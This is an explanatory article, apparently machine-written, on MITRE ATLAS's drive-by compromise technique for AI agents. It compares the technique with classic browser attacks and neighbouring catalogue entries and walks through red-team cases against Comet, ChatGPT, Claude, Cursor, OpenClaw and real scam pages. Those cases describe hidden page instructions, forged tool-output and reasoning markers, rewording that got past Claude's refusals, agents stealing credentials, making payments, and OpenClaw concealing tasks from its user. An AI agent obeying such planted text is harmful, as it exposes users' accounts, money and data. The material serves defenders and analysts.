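# Drive-by compromise of AI agents through malicious web content

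## The MITRE entry and the older browser attack behind it

Drive-by compromise is a way of gaining access to a system by having it load a web page with hostile content. Visiting the page can be enough, even if the victim opens no attachment and installs no program. The term comes from attacks on ordinary web browsers. In April 2025 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, added an entry with the same name (AML.T0078) to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry covers attackers who gain access to an AI system because a user, or an AI agent acting for the user, loads their page.

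Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to compare three hotels, and the assistant reads their websites. One page has white text on a white background telling AI assistants to open the user's email and forward recent messages to a certain address. A person looking at the page wouldn't see this text, but the assistant receives it along with everything else. If the assistant mistakes the text for part of its task, it sends the messages from the user's own account, without anyone having broken into the browser or stolen a password.

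The assistant in this example is a browsing agent, a language model that reads web pages and acts through tools such as clicking, typing, fetching pages or running commands. An AI browser is a web browser or browser extension with a built-in agent that can use sites where the user is already logged in. The hidden passage is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the page's content as text, and has no reliable way to tell which instructions it should obey.

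Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to stop code from one website from reading another website's data. A script on the hotel's page therefore cannot read the mail in the next tab. A browsing agent can read both the page and the mail, since working across sites is much of what people want it for.

### The two catalogues

ATLAS follows the pattern of an older MITRE catalogue, ATT&CK, which covers attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations", and security teams use it as a common vocabulary. It sorts what attackers do by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as Initial Access (getting into the system), and a technique is a way of achieving that goal. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) reports 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise systems in version 20, which was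 released on October 13, 2026 and added several AI-related techniques.

MITRE started ATLAS in 2020. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that AI needs a separate catalogue because traditional security models, though still essential, miss some of the attack paths it opens. Even so, 14 of the 16 tactics in the ATLAS data file point to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AML.T0078 also has a counterpart, the ATT&CK technique T1189, from which it takes its name and part of its wording.

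### How the classic attack works

A drive-by attack begins with a page that the intended victims will visit. MITRE ATT&CK lists this preparation as a separate technique, and *Stage Capabilities* (2021) describes the usual methods. Attackers break into a legitimate site and insert a script, or they alter a script file that the site loads from a cloud storage folder open to anyone. They buy ads through an ordinary ad network and put the script in them. They also post the script in a forum, or register a domain that looks like a familiar one and build their own site. To target a particular industry or region, they choose a site that its people read, which is called a watering hole attack.

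What happens next takes four steps in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1189 Drive-by Compromise*, which reproduces the wording of ATT&CK version 19.1:

1. A user visits the site.
2. Scripts on the page run automatically and check which versions of the browser and its plugins the visitor has. Some attacks need a little help here, such as a user who enables scripts or dismisses a warning.
3. If the scripts find a vulnerable version, the site sends exploit code, meaning input built to trigger a flaw in the browser so that it runs the attacker's instructions. Sometimes the exploit arrives only on a second visit.
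4. If the exploit works and no other protection stops it, the attacker can run code on the user's computer.

Attackers can be quite selective when they profile visitors in the second step. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Drive-by Compromise*, the North Korean group APT37 used a JavaScript profiler called RICECURRY to examine each visitor's browser and choose which malicious code to deliver. Threat Group-3390, also listed there, screened visitors by IP address and attacked only the browsers of those who interested it.

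In 2014 the group that ATT&CK lists as APT19 ran a watering hole attack on forbes.com. Visitors had gone to a well-known site for ordinary reasons, so the usual advice to avoid suspicious pages would not have protected them. The same is true of most watering holes, which is why the ATT&CK entry concentrates on defending the browser by keeping it up to date, blocking scripts and advertisements, and running web content in a sandbox, a compartment with few rights over the rest of the machine. A sandbox limits the damage of a successful exploit unless the attacker can use another flaw to escape it.

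An attacker who succeeds usually gains access to a computer inside the organisation's network. ATT&CK contrasts this with attacks on public-facing servers, which organisations often keep in an outer zone separate from their internal systems.

The October 2024 version of MITRE's T1189 entry also covered attacks without any exploit, in which a compromised site led the visitor to a malicious application that obtained an access token, a credential for the user's account on another service. This was the part of T1189 closest to hijacking an AI agent, since the attacker gained the use of someone's accounts without exploiting a software flaw. The 19.1 wording omits that passage and instead includes a warning that a user who clicks "allow" on a browser notification may be giving a site permission to run JavaScript. As a result, the ATT&CK entry focuses more on exploiting browsers than it did when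 MITRE borrowed the name for ATLAS.

### What AML.T0078 covers

MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020) describes AML.T0078 in three sentences in release 2026.07 of the data file. The first gives two routes to the AI system, through a user's normal browsing or through an AI agent that retrieves information from the web for a user. The second adds that a website can contain a prompt injection, which can change the model's behavior. The third links to T1189 and extends the entry to malicious code that does not target AI directly.

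The agent route is the new part, and the hotel example fits it. No person has to look at the page at all.

The user route is harder to interpret. Its phrase about the normal course of browsing comes almost word for word from T1189, but a user who opens a hostile page does not expose an AI system to it just by doing so. MITRE may mean that an AI also reads the page, as when an assistant in the browser's sidebar summarises whatever is on the screen, or that the page delivers ordinary malware to a computer running an AI system. It does not say which, and the third sentence allows either reading.

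MITRE created the entry on April 16, 2025 and last modified it on May 27, 2026. Many other ATLAS techniques share the second date, so it probably reflects an edit across the catalogue. The entry's only listed tactic is Initial Access. ATLAS files prompt injection under another tactic, Execution, which separates the arrival of the hostile page from the model acting on it.

The platform field for AML.T0078 is "Enterprise". Other ATLAS techniques are labelled "Predictive AI", "Generative AI" or "Agentic AI", with "Agentic AI" used for entries such as poisoning an agent's memory or misusing its tools. "Enterprise" tends to appear on techniques that ATLAS shares with ordinary computer security, such as impersonation and the discovery of cloud services, which is presumably why AML.T0078 has it. Anyone who searches the data file for "Agentic AI" techniques will therefore miss this one, although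 its first sentence mentions AI agents.

Finally, the record has the maturity label "Demonstrated". MITRE introduced these labels in September 2025, some months after it wrote the entry, and MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines them by the evidence behind a technique:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
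- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against such a system.

By that scale, MITRE had strong demonstrations of AML.T0078 but no real attack that it counted under the entry. The label does not measure how often attackers try the technique or how often they succeed. It also seems to conflict with the third sentence of the description, because criminals and spies have delivered ordinary malicious code through websites for well over a decade. The definition of "Realized" requires an attack aimed at AI systems, which is probably why MITRE did not count those attacks. Some related techniques do have the higher label, including the theft of data through an agent's own tools. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so the label could change quickly once MITRE accepts a suitable case.

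### Where the two attacks part ways

The classic attack targets a program with code that, in the standard sequence, works only if the visitor's browser or a plugin has the right flaw. Updating the browser therefore stops any exploit that relies on a flaw the update fixes.

An injected page targets the model's behaviour, and its payload can be a few sentences of ordinary English. The browser can be fully patched and working as intended. The model's readiness to follow the page could be called a flaw, and developers train models to resist it, but whether an attack succeeds is a matter of probability. The same model may ignore one wording and follow another, so neither an attacker nor a defender can tell from a version number whether an attack will work.

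Older drive-by attacks profile visitors to find vulnerable browsers, and attackers can use a similar method to find AI agents. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes an attack in which a website fingerprints its visitors, using details such as browser headers and screen resolution, and shows a poisoned version of the page only to AI agents. This makes the attack harder to investigate, because a person who opens the same address to check what the agent saw gets the harmless page.

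What the attacker gains depends on the agent. MITRE also keeps D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques that reproduces the ATLAS entries. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Local AI Agent*, an attacker who controls an agent's behaviour gains the agent's level of access. For a chatbot that can only summarise pages, that may amount to a misleading summary. For an AI browser, it can mean access to the user's mail and other accounts without defeating the same-origin policy, because the agent already has permission to move between sites. An agent that can operate the whole computer may give the attacker as much access as a browser exploit would. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Clickbait* describes pages that lure such agents into copying malicious code and running it on the user's operating system, which is the same outcome as the older browser attack.

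The two attacks also differ in how long they last. Malware stays until someone removes it, but an injection normally stops affecting the model once the hostile text leaves its context, unless the agent has already saved the instructions to its memory or changed its own settings. ATLAS lists these two exceptions as separate techniques.

### Traces

These differences matter to defenders, who mostly find drive-by attacks by what they leave behind. MITRE ATT&CK's *Drive-by Compromise* (2025) includes a detection strategy for T1189, DET0176, with separate sets of signals for Windows, Linux and macOS computers and for user accounts. No single signal is conclusive, so the strategy looks for a sequence. On Windows, for example, a browser fetches a script from an unfamiliar domain and then starts an unusual program or writes unexpected files, by default within two minutes.

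The left column below lists the main signals. The right column follows from how browsing agents work and does not come from MITRE.

| Signal in DET0176 | After a prompt injection |
|---|---|
| The browser fetches disguised or unusual script files | Often absent, since the payload can be plain text on a page that the agent had reason to read |
| The browser starts a script interpreter or download tool | Absent if the agent only clicks and types |
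| Something alters the browser's memory or loads unfamiliar modules into it | Absent, unless the page also carries an exploit |
| New files appear in temporary folders | Present only if the agent downloads or writes files |
| An account signs in from a new place, or someone reuses its token there | Absent while the agent works in the user's own session |
| An account grants new permissions to an application | Present if the page persuades the agent to approve one |

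An agent in the hotel example could forward the user's mail without triggering any of these signals, because the request would come from the user's usual browser and computer, under a login the user made that morning.

Agents that run commands leave more traces, but these are harder to distinguish from normal activity because coding agents routinely start interpreters and download tools. DET0176 lets defenders exempt accounts where such activity is expected, but an organisation that exempts its coding agents to reduce false alarms will also get no alarm when one is hijacked.

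The most useful evidence is probably the agent's own log of the pages it read and the tools it used. ATLAS recommends this kind of logging and links the recommendation to prompt injection and the misuse of agent tools, but not to AML.T0078. MITRE D3FEND's *Drive-by Compromise* repeats the ATLAS description and so far lists no artifacts for it, meaning the files, processes or network traffic that a defender could watch. Forwarding an email is normal for an assistant, so even with a complete log, an investigator can recognise it as an attack only by comparing it with what the user asked for.

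## How it differs from indirect prompt injection and similar techniques

In the hotel example, the model received the page's text and the user's request in a single sequence, along with the developer's instructions and a record of the agent's earlier steps. The model works out its next action from all of this text. Developers can mark the page as untrusted, but the marks are also text, so whoever writes the page can imitate them.

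In *Site Isolation is Dead* (2026), Lee, Keum and colleagues measured how limiting what a model reads affects its vulnerability to injected instructions. They tested BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser whose agent has a planner, which sets the next subtask, and a navigator, which chooses the clicks and typing. Both read the page, which BrowserOS wraps in tags that mark it as untrusted. The researchers planted instructions to open a certain web address, together with imitations of the tags, and the agent obeyed in 89 of 100 tasks. When they kept the page away from the planner, the navigator tried to obey in only 15. A second model, which compared each proposed action with the user's request, caught all 15. The protected agent completed 14% of ordinary tasks, down from 20%. The researchers had designed their injections to beat the browser's original tags, so an attacker who knew about the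 second model might succeed in some cases.

### From the page to its effect

Suppose a kettle manufacturer runs a website that looks like an independent collection of reviews.

1. The manufacturer publishes the reviews, many of which complain about leaks. It adds a line of white text telling AI assistants to rank its kettle first and leave out the complaints.
2. A shopper asks an agent to summarise reviews of three kettles.
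3. The agent searches the web, opens the site and passes its text to the model. Access ends here, with the manufacturer's words inside the AI system.
4. The model treats the hidden line as part of its task, which is where execution begins. It drops the complaints and puts the leaking kettle first.
5. The shopper reads a confident recommendation and buys the kettle.

Even if the model ignores the hidden line, the first three steps have still happened, and a log of visited pages would look the same. The shopper could also get bad advice without any injection. If the manufacturer had written fake five-star reviews instead, the model would have done what the shopper asked while relying on false information.

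The case studies in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) put the boundary in the same place. In a test on the coding tool Cursor, for instance, the Initial Access step ends once the hostile page is in the model's context window, the text the model can currently read. Execution is a separate step, in which Cursor follows the page's instructions.

### Two entries for one attack

ATLAS lists the second step under LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), which dates from October 2023 and has three subtypes. In a direct injection, the attacker prompts the model directly. The indirect subtype, which includes the hotel and kettle examples, covers text from databases as well as websites. A triggered injection takes effect when the user does something or an event occurs in the victim's systems, such as an email arriving.

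MITRE links AML.T0051 and all its subtypes only to the Execution tactic, although the description says that prompt injections "can be an initial access vector to the LLM" and give the attacker a foothold. One likely reason for this mismatch is that ATLAS had an entry for indirect injection about eighteen months before it had AML.T0078, so the older entry had to cover both how the text arrived and what it did. Execution doesn't fit perfectly either, since MITRE defines that tactic as running malicious code, and the line on the kettle site is an English sentence.

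With so much overlap, someone could reasonably argue that AML.T0078 is redundant:

1. A website that attacks an AI agent does so with text that the model reads and follows.
2. MITRE already counts instructions in text from websites as indirect prompt injection.
3. Every attack on an agent under AML.T0078 is therefore also an indirect prompt injection.
4. A second label for the same attacks tells defenders nothing new.
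5. So AML.T0078 is indirect prompt injection under another name.

AML.T0078 describes how hostile content reaches the agent, while AML.T0051 describes its effect on the model. Either can occur without the other. The manufacturer could put the same line in an email, which would be an injection without a drive-by, and an agent can open the kettle site and ignore the line. The distinction also matters for defence, because a list of approved websites might keep the agent away from the kettle site but would not stop the email. Training the model to resist such instructions should help with both, though not reliably. So the fourth premise is wrong even if the first three are right. The claim that websites attack agents only through text the model reads is also false, as the browser exploit described below shows.

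The objection has some merit regarding the word "compromise". In the classic drive-by attack, access means that the attacker's code is running on the victim's computer. The manufacturer gains nothing from having its page in the model's context until the model follows the instructions on it. MITRE says in its description of AML.T0078 that an injection can change the model's behaviour "when executed", but doesn't say whether an ignored injection counts as access. An incident report that lists only AML.T0078 may therefore describe an injection that was delivered but had no effect, so investigators should record the injection separately if it worked.

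### The neighbouring techniques

Four other ATLAS entries are easy to confuse with AML.T0078. The table gives a version of the kettle attack for each.

| ATLAS technique | What the manufacturer does | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) | Hides the instruction on its own review site, which the agent opens | Initial Access |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | Sends the instruction to a shop's support desk, where the shop's agent reads it | Initial Access, Persistence |
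| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) | Plants false ratings or instructions in a product database that the agent searches | Persistence |
| AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100) | Designs a misleading button that lures the agent into placing an order | Execution |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | Publishes a review-summary tool for agents that secretly removes complaints | Persistence |

In Prompt Infiltration, the attacker uses an application that accepts text from outsiders, such as email, shared documents or a ticketing system, to put a prompt into the victim's own system, then waits for an AI to read it. The prompt may stay there for a long time and affect several users or tools, which is why MITRE also lists the technique under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. In a drive-by compromise, the malicious page stays on the web and the agent has to fetch it.

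The boundary with Tool Data Poisoning is less clear, because websites are also data sources and agents use tools to read them. MITRE addressed this when it revised the Tool Data Poisoning entry on July 31, 2026: "Content retrieved directly from an adversary-controlled website may instead constitute Drive-by Compromise." The revised entry reserves Tool Data Poisoning for sources that the victim controls, trusts or has connected to the agent. But its examples include search indexes and third-party data services, and MITRE wrote "may", so a public review site that the agent reaches through a search tool could still fall under either entry.

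The same sentence makes the fake five-star reviews hard to classify. Tool Data Poisoning explicitly covers false information as well as instructions, and the sentence seems to move both to AML.T0078 when they come from the attacker's own site. But the description of AML.T0078 mentions only prompt injections and malicious code. MITRE doesn't say whether a website that only gives an agent false information has compromised it.

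The same page can fit both AML.T0078 and Clickbait, which describes how a page steers an agent that has already arrived. A deceptive button may be enough to qualify as Clickbait, even if no text addresses the AI. MITRE also lists "prompt-like language" among the lures, so a page that uses it could fit both Clickbait and Prompt Injection.

Tool Poisoning requires the tool itself to be malicious. An ordinary page-fetching tool that returns the kettle site unchanged is working properly, and MITRE expressly excludes "malicious data that a benign tool faithfully retrieves". A poisoned tool can also do harm without manipulating the model. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message but secretly adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. Keeping the agent away from suspicious websites would not prevent that.

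### A comment on someone else's site

The kettle manufacturer owns its website, so its case is easy to classify. In the best-known early case involving an AI browser, the attacker needed only an account on a public forum. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described in August 2025 how a Reddit comment could hijack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Chaikin and Sahib had a commercial interest in the subject, since they work at Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own browsing agent. But they also published a demonstration.

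The instructions were in a Reddit comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag. The user's only action was to click the button to summarise the page. Comet then passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. The agent looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and requested a one-time login code. It read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. An attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

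By Brave's account, it reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged it and introduced a first fix two days later. A retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. On August 13 the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then added a note that further tests had shown Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack, and that it had reported the problem again. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on his own website, Sahib writes that Brave's later disclosures showed the problem extended well beyond one company's poor security practices.

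The step in which Comet obeys the comment is plainly an indirect prompt injection. Access is harder to classify, because Reddit was neither the attacker's website nor the victim's system:

- Drive-by Compromise fits the plain wording of the entry. The user visited a website in the normal course of browsing, and the website contained a prompt injection. MITRE does not require the attacker to own the site.
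- Prompt Infiltration fits in so far as Reddit is a public-facing application that accepts text. But MITRE describes the prompt as entering "the victim's system", and the victim here was a Comet user.
- Tool Data Poisoning would require treating Reddit as a trusted or connected data source, which seems a stretch for a page the user happened to open.

AML.T0078 fits the comment best. The older browser attack supports this label, since it has always included hostile material that attackers place on other people's sites. The July 2026 sentence about "adversary-controlled" websites is compatible with it, because that sentence describes one situation in which AML.T0078 may apply and doesn't exclude others. But MITRE has not directly addressed comments on third-party sites, and another analyst could defend a different label. If the comment had appeared on a company's own customer forum and hijacked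 that company's agent, Prompt Infiltration would fit better.

### A page that attacks the browser first

The main experiment by Lee and colleagues combines the old and new forms of drive-by attack. Browsers such as Chrome give each website its own renderer process, a confined program that draws the page and runs its scripts. This site isolation enforces the same-origin policy even if an attacker takes over one renderer. To reach other sites, the attacker would normally need a second flaw to escape the browser's sandbox.

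An agent gives a malicious page another way to reach beyond its own renderer. The agent runs in a more privileged process, where it receives the user's requests as internal messages from a side panel. Lee and colleagues found that the agents they studied did not check whether these messages came from the panel. Their test page used a memory flaw to take over its own renderer, then sent the agent a forged request, which the agent carried out as if the user had typed it.

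The researchers examined two open-source AI browsers and seven Chrome extensions. Eight of the nine accepted forged requests. The exception, WebPilot, can do little more than summarise pages. All nine leaked stored information, which varied by product and included chat histories, email addresses and API keys (credentials for using a paid model service). In one demonstration, BrowserOS fetched a paper from a test copy of a conference submission site and sent its abstract to the attacker. In another, an extension called Nanobrowser wrote a phishing email based on the user's chat history and sent it from their Gmail account.

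These tests used an older version of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, with known flaws. They show a weakness in how the agents were built, and an up-to-date browser would have protected users from these particular exploits. But the researchers counted, on average, at least one new Chrome flaw every two months that let an attacker run code in a renderer.

Indirect prompt injection works when the model mistakes page text for its user's wishes, as on the kettle site. In this attack, the forged request arrives in the place reserved for the user, so even a model that never obeyed a web page would carry it out. Lee and colleagues also found that ordinary injections failed whenever the task required several actions, while agents given forged requests completed long sequences. That doesn't seem to be a general limit on injections, since Comet followed the Reddit comment through several steps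 on different sites. The failures may reflect the agents they tested or how they generated their injections.

AML.T0078 fits the access step well, because a user or agent loads a hostile page and the page attacks the browser, as in T1189. But MITRE's wording mentions prompt injections on websites and malicious code that does not target AI directly, and leaves out code that targets an AI, which is what this page carries. MITRE's record of an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, doesn't settle whether the technique covers this case. In that attack, a script on a researcher's page takes control of the agent after the victim clicks a link. The record has no Initial Access step and classifies the script running in the victim's browser as Execution.

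The forged request itself is probably closest to the direct subtype of Prompt Injection. The definition of that subtype requires the attacker to be a user of the model, and someone who forges a user's message is not literally one. But MITRE has previously applied the direct label to instructions that reached a model through an altered configuration file, which suggests that it classifies instructions by whether they arrive through a trusted channel.

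After the researchers reported their findings, BrowserOS moved its agent to a small server on the user's own computer. Lee and colleagues found that a hostile page could send forged requests to this server without exploiting any memory flaw, so the attack no longer needed a vulnerable renderer. The page still didn't have to contain any text for the model to read.

### An email opened in a browser tab

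Many people read their email on a website, so an AI browser asked to summarise a message is also retrieving information from the web. Taken literally, AML.T0078 would therefore cover a hostile email.

Prompt Infiltration is a better label than drive-by compromise for a hostile email opened in a browser. MITRE names email as one of the applications the technique covers, and in two case studies it classifies hostile emails under it as the Initial Access step. In one, a user asks Google's Gemini assistant to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions. MITRE doesn't specifically discuss email opened in a browser, but this makes little difference, because the attacker has still placed the prompt in the victim's mailbox and a security team would still look for it in the mail system.

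AML.T0078 applies when an email contains only a link and the agent follows it to instructions on the attacker's website, because the page then delivers the injection. A mail filter that searches messages for hidden instructions would find none in that email.

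## Recorded attacks on chatbots, coding tools and agents

The July 2026 data file from MITRE ATLAS (2026) links the technique AML.T0078 to four of its 68 case studies. The targets were ChatGPT (May 2023), Claude's computer-use agent (May 2025), the coding tool Cursor (June 2025) and the personal assistant OpenClaw (February 2026). Researchers staged all four attacks, and MITRE marks each one as an exercise.

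The catalogue also contains other attacks that start from a web page. In one, Microsoft's Bing Chat reads a website that the user has open in the browser. Text on the page in font size zero makes the chatbot talk like a pirate and coax the user into giving personal details, then into clicking a link that sends those details to the attacker. This seems to fit the user route in AML.T0078 very well, since a person visits a site and an AI reads it. MITRE files the access step as phishing instead, so a count of AML.T0078 cases understates how many web-page attacks the catalogue contains.

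### ChatGPT and the image that carried data out

In 2023, ChatGPT could read websites through plugins, which connected it to outside services. A security researcher who blogs at Embrace the Red placed instructions on a public web page and waited for ChatGPT to fetch the page.

1. A user asked a question that led ChatGPT to open the page with a plugin called WebPilot.
2. The instructions entered the conversation, and ChatGPT followed them by adding an image to its answer.
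3. The image was a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The link pointed to the researcher's server, with the user's conversation attached to the end of the address.
4. ChatGPT displayed the image automatically. To do so it had to request that address, and the request delivered the conversation to the researcher.

The user didn't have to approve anything or click a link. The researcher also got ChatGPT to call the Expedia travel plugin, which had nothing to do with the user's request. An attacker could therefore call plugins other than the one that had opened the page.

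MITRE's case study doesn't mention a fix, but a later one shows that OpenAI restricted this way of getting data out. By September 2025, when the security company Radware attacked ChatGPT, OpenAI had stopped the chatbot from building or altering web addresses that could carry data. Radware got around this by supplying a fixed address for each character, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses. The instructions arrived by email, so MITRE ATLAS doesn't file the attack under AML.T0078, but a web page could presumably carry the same addresses.

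### Claude and the fake human check

ClickFix began as a trick on people. A website tells visitors that something is broken, or that they must prove they are human, and shows a button that copies a command to the clipboard when clicked. The site then tells them to open a terminal, a window for typing commands, and to paste and run the command. The attacker needs no flaw in the browser because the visitor runs the command. Criminals often add the fake check to legitimate websites they have broken into.

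Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* describes how the same researcher tried this on a computer-use agent, which operates a computer's mouse and keyboard. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he showed the attack at a workshop in San Francisco on May 15, 2025. He had used ChatGPT to write most of the web page.

The user only had to ask Claude to visit the page. Claude clicked the button, found the terminal icon, pasted the command and ran it. The command downloaded a script that opened the calculator, a common and harmless way to show that an outsider's code has run. A criminal could have used the same steps to install malware.

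Claude sometimes refused at first. The researcher suspected that the page looked too much like a CAPTCHA, a test for human visitors that Claude had learned to leave to its user. After he reworded the question to address a computer and gave the button a blander label, Claude almost stopped refusing. This is his impression, since he doesn't report how many attempts he made. He also tried a simpler page that displayed the command and asked the agent to type it, which also worked "pretty well".

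Neither his account nor MITRE's includes an approval step. He doesn't mention a fix by Anthropic, Claude's developer. He recommends isolating the agent's computer, limiting its network access and monitoring it, but warns that an isolated machine may still hold source code or access keys worth stealing. He recorded the demonstration before Anthropic released Claude 4, so it is weak evidence of how later models would respond.

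### Cursor and the scraped page

The user had a chance to stop the attack on Cursor. Researchers at Backslash Security built a tool that fetches the text of web pages and connected it to Cursor through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. They hid their instructions in a page's title field, which a browser normally shows only as the tab's label.

When a user asked Cursor to fetch this page, the tool returned the title along with the rest of the content. Cursor treated the instructions as part of its task and prepared a command to find two files containing access credentials and send them to the researchers' server. An attacker with those credentials could run up charges on the victim's accounts or read other private data.

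Cursor asked the user for permission before running the command. MITRE ATLAS says that this "potentially" mitigates the attack. That qualification seems right, because the researchers had encoded the command to obscure its purpose. A developer who had asked for the contents of a web page would have had to notice that an unreadable command was an odd way to get them. The permission request would not protect anyone who approved such requests out of habit. MITRE lists no fix made after the test.

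### OpenClaw and the instructions that stayed

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, answers through ordinary chat apps, and can fetch web pages and run commands. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a single web page to give it instructions that remained after the conversation ended.

They first searched OpenClaw's public code for the files that configure the agent. They also identified the special markers that separate a tool's output from a user's message. Then they registered a web address that looked as if it belonged to OpenClaw and published what appeared to be installation instructions. Partway down the page, they imitated the marker that ends a tool's output and added a fake message in which the user claimed to have checked the installation script and asked OpenClaw to run it. After that message, they added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, in which the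 model agreed to the request.

The victim mistook the site for a genuine OpenClaw resource and asked the assistant to summarise it. OpenClaw fetched the page, accepted the fake message and ran the script. The script added a few paragraphs to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives at the start of every conversation.

After that, whenever the user greeted OpenClaw, it fetched a task list from the researchers' server and carried out the tasks. The added paragraphs told it to say very little about these tasks. The researchers could change the list at any time, so they no longer needed the user to open their page. Security teams call this arrangement command and control. Attackers usually set it up by installing malware that contacts their server for instructions.

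MITRE says the script ran silently and mentions no approval step or fix. Closing the conversation would not have helped, because the next one would have loaded the same file. The user would have had to find and delete the added paragraphs.

### What the agents could do, and for how long

| Target | Powers the attack used | Approval | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Reading pages, displaying images, calling other plugins | None | Until the conversation ended |
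| Claude, 2025 | Operating the whole computer | None | One command, though malware could have remained |
| Cursor, 2025 | Running commands | Required | One theft, but the credentials would work until someone replaced them |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Running commands and changing its own instructions | None | Every new conversation until someone cleaned the file |

The agents that could run commands exposed their users to far more than the loss of a conversation. Claude and OpenClaw both ran a script from the researchers' server, but only the OpenClaw script was written to have a lasting effect. It left paragraphs of English in a file meant for the user's instructions, where a malware scanner would have little reason to flag them. An attacker could have used the Claude demonstration to install ordinary malware, but security software might have found it.

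Four hand-picked demonstrations can't establish a trend, although the later attacks are more serious. Two are by the same researcher, and none includes a success rate over repeated attempts.

In the Claude, Cursor and OpenClaw cases, the user sent the agent to the hostile address. In a real attack, a criminal would usually have to bring the agent there some other way, for instance by getting the page into the search results it consults.

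### Pages that criminals put online

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which describes two campaigns that use web pages to attack AI agents and lists 11 domains. Ten belong to a payment scam, and the other impersonates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Zscaler has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells products that detect such pages, but it published the addresses and explained how the pages work.

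The payment scam targets agents that are trying to solve a programming problem. Zscaler examined one of its sites, a page that poses as documentation for a Python library. The scammers filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when people or their agents searched for help with the library. They also claim that an error will go away only if a $3 developer licence is bought. They put this claim in a block of text positioned outside the visible page and again in the structured metadata that helps search engines classify a site. Zscaler suggests that some agents may give such metadata more weight than ordinary text.

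The agent can pay by card through a Stripe checkout link or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the scammers' wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generates a worthless licence key. Human visitors see the same payment options, so the scam doesn't depend entirely on AI.

Zscaler found the related sites through a GitHub account with ten software projects, each linked to one of the domains. The project names suggest tools for jobs people might well give an agent, such as getting restaurant reservations, watching for new sneaker releases or applying for visas.

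Hidden text on a fake DeBank site tells AI models to treat the site as the official DeBank address and rank it first in answers to questions about the service. A user who trusted such an answer could end up on the scammers' site.

### How the models responded

To test the pages, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with 26 different models. The payments used no real money, and the agent had no spending limit. On the fake documentation site, four models (about 15%) paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't report how often each model paid over repeated attempts, so the results don't show what share of visits would end in a payment. Zscaler also told the agent to work independently, whereas many people would require their approval before an agent spent anything.

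For the fake DeBank site, Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the models which addresses they trusted. The answers depended on what else the models had to read:

- With the official DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 accepted the fake.
- With other web sources but no official site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- With only the fake site, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

This test was easier in one respect, because a question about trust prompts the model to look for signs of fraud. An agent that came across the site during another task might be less careful.

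These results show that real scam pages can manipulate some models in a laboratory. This is stronger evidence than a test on a page that researchers wrote, because the scammers chose the wording and where to hide it. Zscaler says the results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but they don't show that the scam has worked on anyone's agent.

### The search for a victim

No victim is known. The scammers' wallet had received payments, but these were larger than the 0.0012 ether the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier scams. Zscaler's research director, Amit Banker, told SC Media that the scammers may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits of typical agents.

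The published evidence, including the wallet, does not show whether the scam has earned anything. Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, but an agent or a person could have bought the fake licence by card through Stripe, and Zscaler would not be able to see that payment.

Some accounts overstate Zscaler's findings. The summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, states that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses", but Zscaler documents no such losses. By contrast, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a news article for Infosecurity Magazine, points out that the payments to the scammers took place in Zscaler's own tests.

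Other researchers have found hostile instructions on live sites. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of another security company, Palo Alto Networks, uses data from the company's systems. It reports the team's first observed case of a page meant to get past an AI that reviews advertisements. The summary in OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild* also lists attempts to manipulate search rankings, and aims ranging from minor disruption to destroying data.

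These findings show that several kinds of attackers now write web pages for AI systems to read. They don't show how common such pages are, because none of the findings come from a representative sample of the web. A count of the pages also wouldn't show how many agents visit them, or how many of those agents follow the instructions on them.

### Whether "Demonstrated" still fits

The scam pages come from real criminals and target AI agents, so AML.T0078 arguably qualifies for the higher label, "Realized", which requires a real incident.

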